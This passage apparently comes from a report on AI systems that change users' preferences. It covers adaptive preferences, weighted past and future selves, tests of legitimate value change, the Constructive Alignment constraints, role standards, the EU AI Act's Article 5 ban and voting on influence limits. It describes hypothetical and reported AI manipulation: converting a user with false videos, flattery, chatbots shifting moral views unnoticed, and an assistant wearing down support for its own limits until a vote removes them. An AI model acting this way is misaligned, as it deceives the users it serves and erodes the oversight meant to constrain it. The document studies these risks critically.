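The social theorist Jon Elster gave a reason not to treat some current preferences as authoritative. *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for cases like this, in which people stop wanting something because they can't have it. Satisfying these preferences is poor evidence that people are well off, since a lack of options produced them. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the missing option becomes available, while a preference based on experience of both options usually lasts.

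The Overcooked robot that blocks the plates until its partner learns to like onions might produce an adaptive preference. A designer could check by unblocking the plates and seeing what the partner does. This is harder for a whole population. If every popular assistant flattered its users, people might stop wanting criticism, and few would have an alternative to try.

The main objection to Elster is that adapting can be sensible. The philosopher Donald Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), argues that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that people should be able to pursue those they endorse. Someone who can no longer run and comes to love swimming isn't fooling themselves. But an AI system can also influence which preferences a person endorses.

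In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes choosing by a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value, so that no single self has full authority. The main difficulty is setting the weights. In Bob's case, leaving him alone is better than converting him only if his starting self has more than about 65% of the weight, so equal weights favour conversion. The same threshold applies to Diana. A designer who wanted to protect Bob and nudge Diana could give Bob's starting self 70% and Diana's 50%, but would have to justify the difference on grounds other than the numbers.

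Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that treating a person as a series of separate selves overlooks the unity of their life. In Diana's case, a plan to get fit belongs to one person who is tired now and expects to feel better later.

A single user could set their own weights, although the AI may already have influenced the self that sets them. A group would have to agree on weights or let each member choose their own. For a population, a developer would probably use one default for everybody, even though a recovering gambler and a recent religious convert might want very different weights for their past selves. Even if the designer knew everyone's privileged preferences, those preferences could conflict, so the designer would still need an aggregation rule.

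### Judging how the change happened

Bob and Diana have the same ratings, so any repair that uses only ratings treats them alike. A designer can distinguish them by looking at how their preferences change.

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones, in individuals or in society. Ammann proposes judging a change by how far the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it. Someone who goes to concerts in the hope of learning to love jazz passes this test, while someone whom a cult has manipulated into loving jazz fails it, although both end up with the same taste. A person who becomes a jazz fan through a recommender system is somewhere in between.

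Nudging Diana seems legitimate if she installed the trainer because she wanted to exercise more and can mute it whenever she likes, whereas Bob didn't ask anyone to change his beliefs.

However, the ability to stop is weak protection once someone no longer wants to. Converted Bob can still close the app, just as the human in the off-switch game can still press the switch after the robot has talked them into its plan. People may also fail to notice the influence. When a chatbot shifted participants' moral judgements, they said they had not noticed.

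In a group, a legitimate change in one person's preferences can still harm someone else. If honest argument persuades 20 of the hundred people to switch to B, the 40 who always wanted A lose the vote. Most supporters of democracy would accept that result. But if a million people each freely chose the same assistant and remained able to leave it, its slant could still move them all slightly in the same direction, and a test applied to one person at a time might not detect a problem.

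Kanwal and Tran's Constructive Alignment framework combines rules about how people change with limits on how much they change. Unlike the DR-MDP, it separates a person's beliefs from their preferences. It also distinguishes the AI's actions from the design of the interface, for which the designers are responsible. The system tries to improve the person's estimated well-being while meeting five constraints. The table applies these constraints to Bob and Diana, assuming that Bob's videos are false and Diana's trainer is honest.

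| Constraint | What it requires | Converting Bob | Nudging Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Little conflict between a person's wants, goals, identity and values | Depends on his other values | Passes if she wants to be someone who exercises |
| Reflective endorsement | The person, looking back at the end, is content with what happened | Passes | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to the baseline | Fails if the limit is tight | Fails if the limit is tight |
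| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape preferences don't increase | Fails | Passes |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The system keeps the person's options open when it is unsure what they want | Depends on whether he can still change course | Passes if she can turn it off |

Reflective endorsement doesn't protect Bob because Kanwal and Tran judge it by his preferences at the end, as the final reward objective does. They chose this version for simplicity and mention that a designer could ask for endorsement over a longer period.

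Epistemic integrity is the constraint that most clearly separates the two cases. It would also rule out many of the political chatbots that made false claims to persuade people. But Kanwal and Tran limit it to factual errors, so it wouldn't apply to a chatbot that changed someone's moral views without saying anything false.

The constraints can also conflict. Correcting one important false belief might change a person's preferences by more than bounded influence allows. Kanwal and Tran leave the limits, the baseline and the methods of measurement open, and say that each requires a judgement about values. A single user could help make those judgements for their own case. The framework does not yet have a formula for how the preferences of multiple users affect each other.

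Kanwal and Tran want stricter requirements for systems with more influence. It matters a great deal whether that means influence on each user or on all users together. A slanted news summary with a billion readers could have very little influence on each reader but a lot on all of them together.

### Standards for a role

People already expect different kinds of influence from a teacher, a therapist and a shop assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, instead of trying to satisfy preferences. They argue that developers partly do this already when they ask annotators whether a reply is helpful, harmless and truthful.

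The proposed repair for a general-purpose assistant is an ideal of good assistance. Under this ideal, the assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending that one option is clearly best. It lets the person's values grow through exploration and reflection, and doesn't manipulate the person. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help harm them.

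Roles give another reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, because changing habits is part of a trainer's job and spreading conspiracy theories is not part of a news service's job. A group's mediator could have a duty to describe disagreements fairly, even if a vaguer statement would win more support.

The ideal allows people's values to change in "normatively acceptable" ways, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones. For example, a tutor who gives a student a love of mathematics and one who makes the student dependent on constant praise both change what the student wants, but only the first has done the job well.

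One proposal for a system that affects many people is to have everyone with a stake in it negotiate its standards, on the expectation that this will be easier than agreeing on how to rank every possible outcome. If a system hardly affects outsiders, its users can choose their own standards. If there is no agreement, developers could use the standards that people would agree to under fair conditions. But working out those standards again requires predicting people's idealised wishes, which raises the same dispute about who does the idealising.

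### The European Union's ban on manipulative techniques

The European Union has put a limit on AI influence into law. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Nobody may sell or use such a system if all of the following hold:

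- The techniques are meant to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" materially, or have that effect.
- They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A practice is prohibited only if it meets all of the conditions, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage in the Act, includes harms that build up over time. It also exempts lawful psychological treatment, and under it ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

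The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A year after it took effect, no authority had announced any action under Article 5. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* reports that the existing bans remain in force. The amendment also added two bans that start on 2 December 2026. They cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

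Article 5(1)(a) protects people's decisions, not their preferences as such. It fits a chatbot that tricks one person into handing over their savings. It is less clear whether the article covers a system that slowly changes someone's tastes, if they then make a well-informed decision based on the new ones. To apply the test, a regulator also has to establish what people would otherwise have decided.

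The words "group of persons" extend the ban beyond individual victims, but many population effects probably still fall outside it. The ban can apply to unintended effects, but only if the technique is subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive. X's algorithm seems to have shifted opinions as a by-product of showing people engaging posts, so it may not qualify. A shift of one percentage point in a country's opinions might also do no single person significant harm, even if it decided a referendum. Regulators and courts will have to decide how the ban applies to such cases.

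### Voting on the limits

If a population votes on how much influence a system may have, some voters will already be using it. Suppose 52% of people want a strict limit on an assistant's influence, but the assistant makes people more comfortable with it, so support for the limit falls by one percentage point a year. After three years, 49% want the limit, and a vote removes it. The assistant can then influence people faster. Each vote followed the majority at the time, much as the real-time objective follows Bob's current ratings.

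A limit that nobody could change would prevent this, but it would lock in the views of whoever set it, as the initial reward objective does. Judging the limit only by what people think after years of use would resemble the final reward objective and favour an assistant that had won them over.

A society could require two votes, one before a system's release and one after several years of use, and loosen the limit only if both passed. This would make it harder for a system to win approval by changing voters' preferences, but it would also delay changes that people had good reasons to want. Voters at the first vote would already have used earlier systems, which may have changed their preferences too.

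The people who set the limits could also do so without the system's help. A citizens' assembly on AI influence could use human moderators and printed evidence instead of the assistant whose limits it was discussing. Its members would still bring opinions that AI had helped to form, but the assistant couldn't change them further during the discussion. If the system reached some regions years before others, assemblies in both could consider the same question. A consistent difference between their answers could give some idea of how far the system had influenced people's views on its own limits.
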